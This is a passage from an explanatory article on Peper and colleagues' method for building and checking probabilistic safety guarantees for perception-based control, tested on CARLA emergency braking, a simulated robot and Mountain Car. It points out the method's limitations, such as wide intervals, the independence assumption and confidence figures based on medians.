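They tested this on an emergency braking system in the driving simulator CARLA, with the object detector YOLO11. To build the models, they collected 181,000 images in 500 drives towards a parked car at 6 m/s. In another 500 drives, the braking system had to stop the car from 20 m/s, starting 50 metres away. The car crashed in 330 of them, so the true probability of safety was about 34%.

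| Model | Contained the true probability of safety |
|---|---|
| Full method | For every width of distance range tested |
| Confidence intervals without the extra widening | Only for narrow ranges |
| Fitted curve alone, with its own confidence interval | Not for narrow ranges |
| Single estimates without intervals | Never |

The last row gives reason to doubt confusion matrices like those for TaxiNet, which also use single estimates. However, the full method's intervals can be very wide, and an interval from 0 to 1 would always contain the true value. The confidence formula also treats the 181,000 images as independent, although they come from only 500 drives.

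### Checking a verified model against new data

Such intervals can still be wrong if the surroundings change. After verification, Peper and colleagues therefore collect new data and estimate how likely the new error rates are to lie within the model's intervals.

They start by treating all possible error rates as equally likely and update this belief with the new data. Suppose the verified model gives the detection probability as 0.82 to 0.95, and engineers record 100 images in a new city:

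| Detections in 100 new images | Probability that the true rate is between 0.82 and 0.95 |
|---|---|
| 90 | 97% |
| 95 | 61% |
| 60 | Practically 0 |

The middle row shows that the check measures agreement with the old model, not safety. The detector seems to work better in the new city, but the confidence falls because the true rate may be above the interval.

The final guarantee is that, with a certain confidence, the old model still applies, and if it does, the system keeps its rule with at least the verified probability. Peper and colleagues tested the check on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal within 100 steps without hitting a barrier. Its estimates of the goal's position contained random errors, and the researchers simulated a change of surroundings by adding a constant offset.

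| Setting | Number of settings | Robot's success rate | Confidence that the model applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| No offset | 4 | 100% | 65–78% |
| Offset of 2.45 to 3 units | 10 | 2.5–50.5% | 0% |

Under the verified model, the robot's success rate was at least 58%, so the check was correct to reject every setting in which the robot did worse. But these were easy cases, because the robot had to come within 2 units of the goal and every offset was larger than 2 units. The researchers left out smaller offsets because they could not establish whether the model still applied. A real change, such as a slightly worn lens, is more likely to resemble these smaller offsets.

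The confidence figures are also less strict than the guarantee requires. The theorem holds only if the error rates in every state lie within their intervals, and the probability that they all do is at most the confidence for the worst state. Peper and colleagues report the median over all states, since states with few new data points would otherwise dominate the result. The median can be high even if the model is wrong in nearly half of the states, so it doesn't show that the car is safe in a particular situation, such as the last ten metres before a school bus.

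They also applied the method to Mountain Car with noisy images. From two starting states, the model checker showed that the car reaches the top within 200 steps with probability at least 99.9%. In both states, the car was already climbing the final hill at close to its top speed, so the hard part of the task was over.

The size of the grid's tiles strongly affects such results. In one comparison using the same simulated robot, square tiles 1 unit wide gave a guaranteed success rate of 3.6%, and tiles 0.75 units wide gave 69.5%. The larger tiles gave a lower rate because they force the model checker to allow for movements that the robot could never make. However, the smaller tiles lowered the confidence that the model would apply to new data from 46% to 31%.

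If the check rejects a model, engineers can build another from the new data and verify it again. For the simulated robot, building the model took about two minutes of computing, but it required 115,200 estimates with known true positions, 200 in each of 576 tiles. A model for the bus rule would need tiles for the car's speed, its distance from the bus, the signals and the light. Someone would also have to determine the true values on the road.
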